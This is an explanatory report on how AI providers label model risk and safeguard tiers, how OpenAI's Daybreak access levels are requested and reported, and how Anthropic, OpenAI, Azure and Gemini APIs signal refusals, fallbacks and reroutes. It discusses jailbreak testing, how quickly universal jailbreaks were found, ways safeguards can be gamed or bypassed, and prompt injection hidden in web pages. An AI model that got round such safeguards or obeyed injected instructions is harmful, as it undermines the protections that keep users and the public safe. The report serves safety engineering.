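If each harm has its own value, client software can call model A no riskier than model B only if A's value is equal or lower for every harm. This gives a *partial order*, in which some pairs of models can't be ranked. Suppose that, under the same framework, A is Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, while B is High in cybersecurity and Critical in biology. Neither is the lower-risk model. Using the worst value would rate both Critical, and averaging would also make them equal. But A poses more risk to a company whose coding agent can reach production systems, and B poses more risk to a company that runs a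 chatbot for biology students.

Real test results can conflict in this way too. Astra is clearly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in cybersecurity, but the biology results are mixed. The non-profit SecureBio found that Astra had the highest score it had yet seen on one biology test, 57.8%. On another, Astra scored 61.6% and Sol scored 67.6%. A six-point gap on one test is a weak reason to prefer either model, and it would be reasonable to give both the same biology class. Publishing every score as a separate value would give client software many differences that mean little.

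Separate values for each harm make rules longer. A company has to set a ceiling for each one, such as "at most High in cybersecurity and below High in biology", and many companies have no one qualified to choose. With a single scale, the designer makes that choice for every customer by deciding how much cyber risk equals how much biological risk. It would be better for someone to publish recommended ceilings for common uses, which each company could adopt or change.

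### Two definitions of a safeguard tier

A provider could define a safeguard tier by the measures it has installed. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which it maintains for models that could help with non-novel weapons, are close to such a tier. They include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who report weaknesses, and security controls. The provider knows which measures are active, so it can assign the label immediately and update it whenever the measures change.

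A tier defined by a list of measures is easy to game, because a provider could install a classifier that catches almost nothing and still claim the tier. Anthropic partly closes this gap by requiring classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, but that is a performance requirement, and only testing can show that a classifier meets it. A list of measures also becomes less informative over time, because it stays accurate even after attackers find a way past everything on it. Anthropic now considers lists of specific controls "overly rigid" for future models and prefers to ask what argument a developer could make that the risk is low.

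The rival definition is how well the deployment resists determined attempts at misuse. The usual test is a set of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts or techniques meant to get a model past its safeguards. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry benchmarking group MLCommons, proposes measuring a system's safety first with ordinary prompts and then under a standard set of attacks. Both results are worth publishing, because a system that is unsafe to begin with may get only slightly less safe under attack, and the drop alone could make it look robust.

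This definition is closer to what a risk rule needs, but providers can game it too. The easiest way is to train a model on the test prompts. For the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card, OpenAI guards against this by generating half the prompts with an automated attacker that it didn't use in training. It also acknowledges that the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models, which makes those models' scores look worse. A tier has to describe all the layers of protection together, but these tests measure only one, because they leave out the classifiers that protect the model in production.

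A refusal rate also means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the safeguards would have about a 41% chance (0.915<sup>10</sup>) of holding against ten attempts and about a 1% chance of holding against fifty. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better. OpenAI runs a second kind of test with attackers that adapt, in which the model passes at a given number of attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A tier could be defined in the same way, for example as resistance to a hundred attempts by a skilled attacker.

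Refusal rates also count all failures equally, even though a jailbreak that unlocks a textbook example is much less serious than one that unlocks a working attack. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to develop a way of scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability the attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover the jailbreak. According to SecurityBrief UK, the four scores add up to a severity rating from "informational" to CJS-4, the critical band, and reviewers can raise the result but not lower it. Anthropic has presented the scheme as a draft and asked for criticism.

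A safeguard tier could be the severity of the worst jailbreak that the provider knows about and hasn't fixed. This would be easy to understand, but it would reward providers for not looking. A company that pays nobody to search will know of no serious jailbreaks and get the best tier. The label would therefore have to include who searched, for how long and with what access.

A model's measured resistance to jailbreaks can also go out of date quickly. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. The institute developed a single-exchange jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. A tier measured before launch may therefore be wrong by the end of the first week, or sooner if the jailbreak method becomes public.

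The best solution is to use measured resistance as the tier and to attach a list of the safeguards in place when testers attacked the system. When the provider changes a classifier, the list no longer matches the deployed system and the measurement lapses, however recent it is. A new jailbreak should also cancel the tier until the provider has fixed the weakness and tested again.

### Class belongs to the model and tier to the deployment

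A provider has to attach the capability class to the model and the safeguard tier to the deployment, because one model can run behind different protections. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes a programme under which approved defenders used GPT-5.6 Sol in August without its system-level cybersecurity guardrails. Their deployment had Sol's usual class but a lower tier. OpenAI also applies different safeguards in its API and in Codex, its coding agent, so the tier can differ between products even for the same customer and model.

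According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on Sol and trained it both to refuse less and to do better at tasks such as finding unknown flaws. Refusals are a safeguard, but the extra skill is a capability, so the new model's capability class needs to be assessed separately, even if it turns out to be the same as Sol's.

Refusal training complicates the division because the safeguard is in the weights, so OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse. Its published cybersecurity results for Astra likewise reflect the access it gives approved defenders, not the default configuration. A class should also describe what the model can do with the best tools an attacker could plausibly give it, since OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers partly to a "tool-augmented" model.

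A capability class should be attached to an exact model ID, never to an alias. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* listed `gpt-5.6-cyber` as the default version for the alias `gpt-daybreak-red-latest`. If OpenAI pointed the alias at GPT-6 Cyber, the same name would refer to a model classed as Critical instead of High.

Client software cannot work out the safeguard tier from the capability class. The second version of OpenAI's framework sets no safeguard standard for Critical models, and in it OpenAI promised to halt further development of any such model until it had specified one. In August 2026 OpenAI announced plans to revise the framework, and on 1 September it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. A customer can therefore infer from the "Critical" label that OpenAI considers strong safeguards necessary, but not which ones it has installed.

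The publisher of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, cannot guarantee any safeguard tier. Google DeepMind warns that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguards trained into a model or deployed with it. The model still has a capability class, but that class may need to be higher. OpenAI counts releasing weights as a change that can make earlier reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards inapplicable. Its testers would then consider what an attacker could achieve by training the model further.

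A company can still host an open-weight model behind its own classifiers, and a safeguard tier for that deployment can be meaningful. Customers can use the tier to judge how well the service screens their own agents and users. The safeguards protect the rest of the world much less, since a determined attacker can download the model and avoid the service.

### What a usable label contains

Client software can use a capability class only if it can determine what the class refers to, who decided it and whether it is still current. The table shows a possible minimal label for Astra's cybersecurity class. OpenAI doesn't publish such a label, but most of the values come from its documents.

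| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Subject | The exact model ID of GPT-6 Astra |
| Harm domain | Cybersecurity |
| Value | Critical |
| Certainty | Threshold met (other values: treated as met, cannot rule out) |
| Framework and version | OpenAI Preparedness Framework, version 2 |
| Evidence | GPT-6 Astra System Card, with the date of the edition |
| Evaluator | OpenAI, with outside testing by Irregular |
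| Date of decision | 1 September 2026 |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model or framework changes |

The evidence field needs the edition date because providers correct their documents. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September and had revised it by the end of the month, partly to correct health scores that a faulty test set-up had distorted. The evaluator field lets customers give an outside laboratory's rating more weight than a company's rating of its own product. In this example OpenAI decided the rating, so it isn't independent, even though Irregular took part in the testing.

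The six-month expiry is a suggestion, based on the longest interval between Anthropic's Risk Reports. A capability class needs an expiry date even though the weights don't change, because better tools and prompting methods can reveal abilities that the first testers missed. A safeguard tier needs the same fields, with a deployment as the subject. It also needs to list the safeguards and state how much effort went into attacking them. It should expire within weeks, and the provider must be able to withdraw it at any time.

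Finally, the value field needs three ways to record that a model has no High or Critical rating: "not assessed" if nobody has tested it, "below threshold" if it was tested and did not reach the threshold, and "no threshold defined" if it was tested but the developer's framework has no level to compare the results with, as is the case for Anthropic's models in cybersecurity. Only "below threshold" is evidence of lower risk, and only until the label expires.

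## How access levels are requested and reported

Access level is the only one of the three labels that client software can already set in a request and read back in the response, at least at OpenAI. The field is called `access_programs`, and so far it covers only Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for security work. The programme began in February 2026 as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code can look the same whether the sender wants to fix them or exploit them. OpenAI therefore vets the sender as well as screening the request.

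### From approval to request

In late November 2026, a company had to go through four steps to use Daybreak in the API, according to OpenAI:

1. The company fills in an application form. Persona, a verification firm, collects proof that the business is genuine, and OpenAI then decides whether the company qualifies for Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red or both.
2. An owner of the company's API organisation switches on the approved tier for a project. The default project isn't eligible, and someone who owns only the project can't change the setting.
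3. The owner allows up to about 15 minutes for the change to take effect.
4. The client sends a request with a key from that project, an approved model ID, and `access_programs.cyber` set to `standard`, `daybreak_blue` or `daybreak_red`.

Red also requires the organisation to enforce single sign-on. GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red and, by default, a list of IP addresses that requests may come from. Requesting `daybreak_red` does not switch the client to a cyber model, so the client must still name the model it wants.

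The project setting caps the access level, and the client chooses a level up to that cap for each request. A security team can therefore send routine code review requests with standard safeguards and use Blue only for malware analysis. In OpenAI's Agents API, which runs whole agent sessions, the client chooses the level per session.

The 15-minute delay applies to changes in general, so it probably also applies to switching a tier off. A leaked key may keep its reduced safeguards for 15 minutes after its owner switches the tier off.

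OpenAI says Blue approval covers a particular person or service, organisation and project, model, and product, so a policy engine can't safely record it for a whole company. Approval also covers only internal security work: customers may not use Daybreak in customer-facing applications or pass it on to third parties, except through a separate partner programme. `access_programs` has no place for that condition. A company that runs both a security team and a customer chatbot has to enforce it in its own software, for example by never routing the chatbot's traffic to a project with Daybreak enabled.

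### When the client leaves the level out

Client software written before Daybreak existed will not set `access_programs` at all. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, in a copy from 8 October 2026, gives the rules for this case. They depend on whether OpenAI has assigned the model a "Cyber tier":

- A model without a Cyber tier normally uses standard safeguards.
- A Blue-tier model uses Daybreak Blue if the caller is authorised. Otherwise it falls back to standard, unless the model requires Daybreak.
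- A Red-tier model uses Daybreak Red and requires authorisation.

If a request needs Daybreak access that the caller lacks, the API returns HTTP status 403, the standard code for "forbidden".

The Blue-tier rule can unexpectedly change a program's access level even when its code stays the same. If an owner enables Blue on a project for a new malware-analysis tool, an older program in that project that calls a Blue-tier model without setting a level would also start to run under Blue. GPT-6 Sol may well be a Blue-tier model, because OpenAI tells customers who want standard safeguards on it to set `standard`. GPT-6.1 Terra is an exception, since omitting the level always gives standard safeguards there.

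A client can avoid the whole problem by sending an explicit level with every request, including `standard`.

### One tier, several meanings

The effect of a tier depends on the model. The table shows the combinations that OpenAI listed on 30 November 2026.

| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
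| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, but reduced refusals are possible if the organisation has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for existing customers only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
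| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

An ordinary model upgrade can therefore change the safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. If a company with only Blue approval replaces `gpt-6-sol` with `gpt-6.1-sol` and leaves `daybreak_blue` in place, its requests go from reduced refusals back to standard safeguards. This change is in the safe direction, but the security team's malware tool may stop working, and the team may not know why.

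GPT-6 Astra is harder for a policy engine to handle because two organisations can send the same request, with the same model ID and the same `daybreak_blue`, and get different safeguards if one of them also has Red approval. OpenAI's onboarding guide and troubleshooting page, both from November, describe Astra as keeping standard safeguards under Blue and don't mention this exception. A company that copied its rules from either page could wrongly assume that standard safeguards applied.

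Safeguards also depend on which interface a request uses. GPT-6.1 Terra always has standard safeguards on Chat Completions, an older OpenAI interface, regardless of the customer's approval. OpenAI warns that an ordinary response from Terra doesn't confirm that Daybreak is on.

### Blue and Red cover different work

`daybreak_blue` and `daybreak_red` cover different kinds of work, although a menu listing them after `standard` might suggest three roughly even steps. When the tiers began in August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that customers could use Blue to check whether a patch works, but not to find out whether a newly discovered flaw can be exploited. Red customers had GPT-5.6-Cyber for that. In *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*, Morris describes the model as designed for security requests that general-purpose models often refuse.

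OpenAI has a benchmark that measures how often a model refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, according to SiliconANGLE. The Blue tier is meant for everyday defensive requests, so a high refusal rate on advanced tasks would not show that it fails at its purpose. OpenAI would have to test those everyday requests to find out what Blue adds.

Blue may make little difference to a request for an exploit. In August, OpenAI said that requests can be blocked by the system around the model or refused by the model itself. Daybreak could reduce some of those blocks, but this will not make GPT-5.6 Sol comply if it has learned to refuse exploit development. GPT-5.6-Cyber differs because OpenAI trained it to refuse less.

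Red also covers more than one model. By November it reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol as well, so a rule that checks only for `daybreak_red` can't distinguish an ordinary model from a specially trained one.

A company should therefore write its rules for each combination of model and tier, not for the tier alone. This matters most when the model can use tools. OpenAI warned, in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and misalignment. An agent trained to refuse fewer exploit requests may be less likely to refuse one that an attacker has hidden in a web page. A company has good reason to give GPT-5.6-Cyber fewer tools than GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue, even if the same team has approval for both.

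### What the response reports

The response also has an `access_programs` field. OpenAI defines its `cyber` value as the "effective" access programme used for that response, so it reports the level applied, not necessarily the one requested. If a client sends no level and gets `daybreak_blue` back, OpenAI's default rules chose Blue.

If the default rules fall back to standard, the field is `null`. A 25 November copy of OpenAI's *Cancel a response* shows this in a sample response from `gpt-6.2-astra`. This choice is unfortunate because many programs treat null and missing fields alike. A client could therefore confuse a response under standard safeguards with one from which an intermediary has removed the field.

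A client that sends `standard` explicitly should get `standard` back. It can then treat anything else, including `null`, as a reason to stop.

OpenAI seems to have added the `access_programs` field between late August and early October 2026. The October reference lists it directly after the response's ID, where a copy of *Responses* from 27 August lists the creation time. Earlier logs probably don't record the access level, so a company that wants to know which safeguards applied to an agent in July will have to work them out from old settings.

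The field also reports only the programme, not the safeguards. If a response from GPT-6 Astra contains `daybreak_blue`, the client still has to know whether the organisation has Red approval and look up the combination in a table on a help page. OpenAI's systems must already work out which safeguards to apply to each request, so the API could return the result in a second field, with a value such as `standard` or `reduced`. Customers would then not need to maintain their own copies of the table.

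Another OpenAI field, `service_tier`, has worked similarly for speed and price. The client can request a processing mode such as `flex` or `fast`, and the response gives the mode OpenAI used, which OpenAI warns may be different. Sometimes only the name differs, as when a request for `fast` comes back as `priority`. A client that required identical values would flag this correctly handled request as an error. Client software that compares requested and applied values therefore needs a published list of equivalent values.

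Access levels need stricter treatment than speed. A company can usually tolerate a slower answer, but an answer produced under the wrong safeguards may break its rules. OpenAI is right to return a 403 error when a client explicitly requests Daybreak without having access, instead of answering at some other level.

### Access in the model name

OpenAI has tried two other ways of encoding access levels, and the simpler is to put the level in the model's name. On Amazon Bedrock, Daybreak Blue is named `openai.gpt-daybreak-blue-5.6-sol` and Daybreak Red is named `openai.gpt-5.6-cyber`. OpenAI's API had similar aliases when the two tiers began in August.

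Using the model name to indicate the access level is convenient because logs, invoices and lists of permitted models already contain the name. The client can identify the level before sending a request, and an intermediary can pass the name along without any specific support for Daybreak.

The Blue alias appeared under three names in August and early September, so a rule that looked for one exact spelling would have missed the other two. It was `daybreak-blue-latest` in OpenAI's changelog on 11 August, `gpt-daybreak-blue` on a help page on 20 August, and `gpt-daybreak-blue-latest` in OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* in early September. A later copy of the changelog uses the newest name even in the entry dated 7 August.

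The paired names also did not show that the tiers differed in capability. The Blue alias led to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ordinary customers used, with different safeguards. The Red alias led to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which also had different safeguards, plus extra training that changed what the model could do.

According to the help page, Blue customers could use either the alias or the ordinary ID, `gpt-5.6-sol`. An approved project could therefore get Blue under the name that everyone else used for standard access. A name can indicate the access level only if every caller who uses it gets the same level, but OpenAI now warns that what an alias resolves to can depend on the caller's approval.

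Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but only Fable 5 has the full set of classifiers. A company that doesn't want the less protected version can forbid the name `Mythos`. But software can't tell from the names that the two share a model, so capability test results for one would not automatically carry over to the other. The name Mythos 5 also doesn't identify the exact safeguards, because Anthropic planned different ones for cyberdefenders and biologists.

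If Anthropic gave each combination its own name, the list would grow quickly. With two settings for each area of harm, every model would need four names for two areas and eight for three.

### Access in a parameter or an account

A request parameter avoids this growth because the model keeps one name and OpenAI can add another kind of access next to `cyber`. It has not yet done so for biology. Its trusted-access programme for life sciences research has separate models, such as `gpt-rosalind-research`, so a policy engine has to read cybersecurity access from a parameter and biology access from the model name.

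Software between the client and the provider can drop a parameter. If a client asks for `standard` through a router that doesn't recognise `access_programs` and drops it, OpenAI applies its default, which is Blue for a Blue-tier model in an enabled project. The client can catch the mistake by checking the response, unless the router drops the field there too.

Any program that holds the project's key can also request the highest level the project allows, so a bug or an intruder could change the parameter from `standard` to `daybreak_red`. The safest arrangement is to enable Red only in a separate project whose key the company's other programs don't have.

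The remaining option is to record the access level only in the customer's account. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, from June 2026, distinguishes GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards from GPT-5.5 with "more precise safeguards" for verified defenders. The model is the same, and the customer's approval determines which safeguards apply. This is convenient because client software needs no changes and no access setting can be left out of a request by mistake. It is also hard to abuse, since a program can't gain approval by editing a request.

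But the client can't see an account setting in the request or response. If a contractor tests an agent in its own account and a customer then runs it in another, the safeguards may differ even though the code and model are the same. The exception for GPT-6 Astra is left over from this design, because the organisation's Red approval changes what Blue does but doesn't appear in the request.

The three methods work best together. The account should set the limit, the request should specify a level within it, and the response should report the level and the safeguards that applied. OpenAI's current design does all of this except report the safeguards.

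### Access can change overnight

A customer can also lose access for reasons unrelated to its software. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Trump administration's order to cut off foreign nationals, and customers the order did not target also lost access.

The order depended on the nationality of the people using the models. Anthropic's model catalogue has no field for nationality, and neither a model ID nor an API key reveals it. A company with staff in several countries might not have known the nationality of everyone whose work reached the model. To apply such an order only to the people it covered, Anthropic would have needed customers to pass on information about their users, which raises privacy problems.

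Client software also needs the reason a model has become unavailable. If the provider has retired the model, the company using it has to switch to another permanently. If the company lacks approval, it can apply. If a government has suspended access, the company may need only a temporary substitute. A bare error doesn't distinguish between these cases. An access field with a status, a reason and the date of the last change would let the software respond differently to each.

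Smaller changes happen more often. In August 2026 OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individuals, who had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI also required individual users to have a physical security key by 1 September, a deadline it changed to 1 October in a later version of the rules. A user who no longer has a qualifying key registered can lose approval, and registering a new one doesn't automatically restore it.

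OpenAI can also suspend access when it detects suspicious cybersecurity activity. A customer can attach a `safety_identifier`, a stable code for each end user, to its requests. OpenAI may then suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without these codes, the whole organisation can lose access because of one user's behaviour.

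## How a response shows that a safeguard acted

Client software needs to detect whether a safeguard has withheld an answer, cut it short or passed the request to another model. Some providers report this in the fields of a normal response, and Anthropic's fields are the most detailed. Others return an error, and some checks leave no documented trace.

### A refusal and a fallback on Anthropic's API

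In the earlier example, a coding agent asks Claude Fable 5 to fix a security hole and the cybersecurity classifier declines the request. As of late November 2026, the main fields of the response would look like this:

```json
{
  "model": "claude-fable-5",
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": {
    "category": "cyber",
    "explanation": "(a sentence for people to read)"
  },
  "content": []
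}
```

The HTTP status is still 200. For every stop reason other than a refusal, `stop_details` is `null`. Anthropic gives `category` five named values:

- `cyber`: the request could help someone cause harm through a cyberattack.
- `bio`: the request could help someone cause biological harm.
- `frontier_llm`: the request could help someone build a competing AI model, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict.
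- `reasoning_extraction`: the prompt asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer.
- `general_harms`: the request falls under another part of the usage policy.

A refusal is not always a sign of danger. For example, a developer could trigger `reasoning_extraction` just by adding a field called `reasoning` to a tool's input. A company that treated every refusal as a possible attack would investigate harmless cases like this one.

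The category can also be `null` if the refusal doesn't fit any named area. Anthropic describes this as a normal, permanent value, so a named category won't replace it later. An alert that covers only named categories will miss these refusals, so Anthropic tells developers to test `stop_reason` first.

Client software shouldn't parse the explanation, because its wording can change. The sample refusals in AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* and in Anthropic's documentation both have the `cyber` category, but their explanations are worded differently.

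Even a named category leaves out much that a risk rule could use, including the classifier's version. Without the version, the client can't tell whether the safeguard that acted is the one testers attacked when they measured the deployment's safeguard tier. These fields also cover only classifiers. If the model declines in its text because of its training, the response may look like an ordinary answer to client software.

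If the client has enabled fallback, the API runs the same request on another model and returns a single response:

```json
{
  "model": "claude-opus-4-8",
  "stop_reason": "end_turn",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "fallback",
      "trigger": {"category": "cyber", "type": "refusal"},
      "to": {"model": "claude-opus-4-8"},
      "from": {"model": "claude-fable-5"}
    },
    {"type": "text", "text": "I have fixed the input check."}
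  ],
  "usage": {
    "iterations": [
      {"model": "claude-fable-5", "type": "message"},
      {"model": "claude-opus-4-8", "type": "fallback_message"}
    ]
  }
}
```

The `model` field now names Opus 4.8. The `fallback` block marks where one model's output ends and the next model's begins, and includes the reason for the switch. The `iterations` list has an entry for every attempt, including the one the classifier declined.

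When a fallback answers after a refusal, `stop_reason` is `end_turn`, the value for an answer that ended normally. A client that counts refusals only by that field will therefore miss these refusals.

If all the models in the chain decline, the response is a refusal, but the last model still gets a `fallback_message` entry. The entry alone therefore doesn't show that a fallback model answered the request, so Anthropic's sample code checks both fields.

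When the requested model declines, `from` in the `fallback` block repeats the name the client sent, which may be an alias, while `to` always contains the resolved model ID. A company that wants an exact record of both models has to look up the first one separately.

### When the model changes partway through an answer

Many clients *stream* answers, receiving the text in pieces as the model writes it. The first event in the stream, `message_start`, contains the model's name. If a classifier declines the request before any output, Anthropic waits for the fallback model to start before sending `message_start`, so the event contains the fallback model's name.

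A classifier can also intervene after the model has begun to answer, when `message_start` has already identified the model as Fable 5. The API closes the unfinished block and inserts a `fallback` block, and Opus 4.8 continues from the partial text. A client that records the model only at the start will attribute the whole answer to Fable 5, including any tool calls that Opus 4.8 made. To attribute the answer correctly, the client has to read the `to` field in the `fallback` block and the list of attempts in the stream's final `message_delta` event.

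Tool calls made before the change are a bigger problem. Suppose Fable 5 writes a call that edits a configuration file, and a classifier then stops the model in the middle of the next sentence. A client that runs each tool call as soon as it arrives will already have edited the file. Anthropic passes only the partial text to the fallback model, so Opus 4.8 doesn't receive the call and may issue the same edit again. Anthropic also tells clients to drop such calls from the conversation before the next request, which would leave no record of the edit in the history.

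The safest approach is to hold all tool calls until the stream ends, then discard any that came before the last `fallback` block. This slows the agent, but every call it runs will come from a model that finished its turn.

Without streaming, a refusal partway through an answer looks almost as if the classifier had acted before any output, because the API leaves out the partial answer and the fallback model starts afresh. The only difference is that the declined attempt has a nonzero output token count in `iterations`. This may matter to an investigator because it shows that the model had begun to comply.

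### Later turns without a fallback block

After a fallback, Anthropic remembers for about an hour which model answered. Later requests in the same conversation go straight to that model if they include the `fallbacks` setting. Anthropic calls this *sticky routing*, and it means customers don't pay for attempts that the classifier would predictably decline again.

Suppose Opus 4.8 takes over the coding agent's conversation, and the agent later sends a request to rename a variable. Opus 4.8 answers that request too, but the response has no `fallback` block because no model declined the request on this turn. A client that checks only for `fallback` blocks would wrongly attribute the response to Fable 5.

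The client can recognise such a turn because the `model` field names Opus 4.8 and `iterations` has a `fallback_message` entry but no entry for Fable 5. The response doesn't give the original reason for the change, so a client that needs the reason has to save it from the earlier turn.

Sticky routing is also "best-effort", so Fable 5 may be tried again at any time. A conversation can therefore switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and back even if the client's code and settings stay the same. Software should check which model responded on every turn instead of assuming a switch is permanent.

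Anthropic stores the routing decision as a hash of the start of the conversation, together with the model that answered, and applies it across the customer's organisation. If a company copies one conversation to several agents, some of them could conceivably start on Opus 4.8 because another agent received a refusal. Anthropic doesn't discuss this case, but its description of the mechanism seems to allow it.

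### What error monitoring misses

Operations teams commonly watch the share of requests that return an HTTP error. Refusals on Anthropic's API have status 200, so an agent could have half its requests refused without that share changing. Batches, in which a client submits many requests to be processed together, have the same problem because a refused item has the result type `succeeded`.

Anthropic recommends recording one event for each refusal and one for each answer from a fallback model, then raising an alert if the two counts differ. Sticky routing can hide a difference. Suppose a classifier declines ten requests and the fallback model answers four of them. In the same period, sticky routing sends six other requests straight to the fallback model. Both counts are ten, even though six of the declined requests went unanswered. A company can avoid this by counting sticky turns separately,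 which it can identify because they have no entry for the requested model.

Unanswered refusals can increase even if the classifier has not become stricter, because the API skips a fallback model that is overloaded or has reached the customer's rate limit. The API then returns the refusal and names a model to retry in `stop_details.recommended_model`. Monitoring software needs to record this field to distinguish these refusals from a change in safeguards.

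Software can also miss refusals when an agent starts other agents. The `fallbacks` setting doesn't carry over to model calls made while a tool is running, so a main agent may have a fallback while its subagents have none. A single turn can also produce several refusals, one from each subagent. The software has to record refusals for every request, because the final answer may come from a main agent that received no refusal.

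### Errors and refusals on OpenAI's API

OpenAI reports its cybersecurity blocks as errors with the code `cyber_policy`. According to OpenAI in late November 2026, for most customers the code means that OpenAI has temporarily revoked their access because of suspicious activity. For customers with Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI doesn't keep their data, it can also mean that OpenAI has blocked a single suspicious request.

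Client software can carry on with other work after a single blocked request, but if OpenAI has revoked access, further requests will fail too. OpenAI mentions a seven-day period for such limits. The code alone doesn't distinguish a blocked request from revoked access, so a customer with Zero Data Retention may have to tell which applies by checking whether its harmless requests also fail.

In a streamed answer, a `cyber_policy` error can arrive among the other events. By then the server has already sent its HTTP status, normally 200, and the client may have shown part of the answer to a user. Monitoring software that checks only HTTP codes can therefore miss blocks at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has to read the events in the stream as well.

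OpenAI's early November API reference also lists a content type called `refusal`, which contains the model's explanation of why it declined. If a filter cuts off an answer, the response is marked incomplete with the reason `content_filter`. Together with `cyber_policy`, these let developers distinguish a refusal by the model, a filtered answer and an enforcement action. Anthropic's `stop_reason` doesn't distinguish between the three.

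By 25 November the error object also had a field called `misalignment`, according to OpenAI. The name suggests a link to OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour. If so, client software could distinguish a block caused by the agent's behaviour from one caused by the user's request.

OpenAI uses a different signal for models that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A proposed action comes with a list called `pending_safety_checks`, in which each check has an ID and, optionally, a code and a message. When the client returns a screenshot of the result, it can list the checks that its developer has acknowledged. This design is useful because the warning arrives before the client carries out the action, so the client can stop and ask a person first.

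### How OpenAI rerouted Codex requests

In February 2026, some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, got answers from a model they had not chosen. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) covers the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers sent high-risk traffic from it to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in that area. Users could regain access to the newer model by joining the Trusted Access programme.

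In *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News post, a user reports that Codex became slower and felt different on the afternoon of 12 February. The user turned on detailed logging and found `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in the response's `model` field. The API had therefore identified the model correctly, but the program on the user's screen had not shown the switch. The log entry contained no reason for the switch, so the user could only guess that the cyber safeguards were responsible. That guess fits OpenAI's description, although the user later reported being rerouted again despite having passed verification.

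OpenAI added a warning to Codex four days later. The change, recorded in OpenAI's *codex-api* (2026), made Codex compare the model it had requested with the one the server reported, including when the model changed partway through a stream. If the two differed, Codex showed one warning per turn that explained the move to GPT-5.2 and directed the user to verification. Other programs built on Codex received the warning as text beginning with "Warning:", inserted as though the user had written it.

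On 17 February OpenAI added a notification called `model/rerouted` for those programs. The schema in OpenAI's *Feat: add model reroute notification* has fields for the original model, the new model, the conversation, the turn and the reason. A program could use these fields to stop an agent after a reroute without searching for a phrase in a message.

The `reason` field was less reliable than it looked. It had only one permitted value, `highRiskCyberActivity`, and the warning a day earlier had attributed any difference between the two model names to the cyber safeguards. If Codex chose the reason for the notification in the same way, the client inferred it rather than receiving it from the classifier. According to OpenAI's *codex-protocol* (2026), the notification should eventually cover other causes, such as capacity planning. The server would then have to supply the cause, because a mismatch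 in names would no longer be enough to identify it.

OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 from the Codex web platform on 2 June, according to Daniel Vaughan's *The June–July 2026 Model Sunset* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI described a different approach, in which some GPT-5.6 requests involving cybersecurity or biology went through an additional automated check. While the check ran, Codex users might be offered a retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promised that Codex would not silently switch models through this control, but the promise didn't cover other kinds of switches.

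By late July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer mentioned Luna. A check could delay an answer, which then either continued or didn't appear. For a company that has tested only one model, this is better than a silent switch to another, because any answer still comes from the model it tested.

OpenAI doesn't name an API field that shows a safeguard check was passed, so the only sign may be a slower answer. A client can't infer much from that, since answers are slow for many reasons. In June, OpenAI also warned that if an account made many risky requests, all its requests to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could temporarily be checked, whatever their subject. A harmless request might therefore be delayed because of what another user of the account did earlier.

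### Content filters on Azure and Gemini

Microsoft and Google also return results from content filters, which look for offensive or harmful text. Microsoft says that when Azure blocks a request, it returns either an error or a response whose `finish_reason` is `content_filter`.

Azure can return more detail as annotations. A June 2025 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* describes a result for each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Each result has a severity (safe, low, medium or high) and a value called `filtered`, which is true if the filter blocked the text. Customers can get annotations even for filters they have set not to block anything.

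Unlike Anthropic's fields, these annotations can show that a filter ran and found no problem. A client has to read both values, however, because `filtered` is false both when the text is rated "safe" and when the filter found something serious, rated "high", but the customer's settings let it through.

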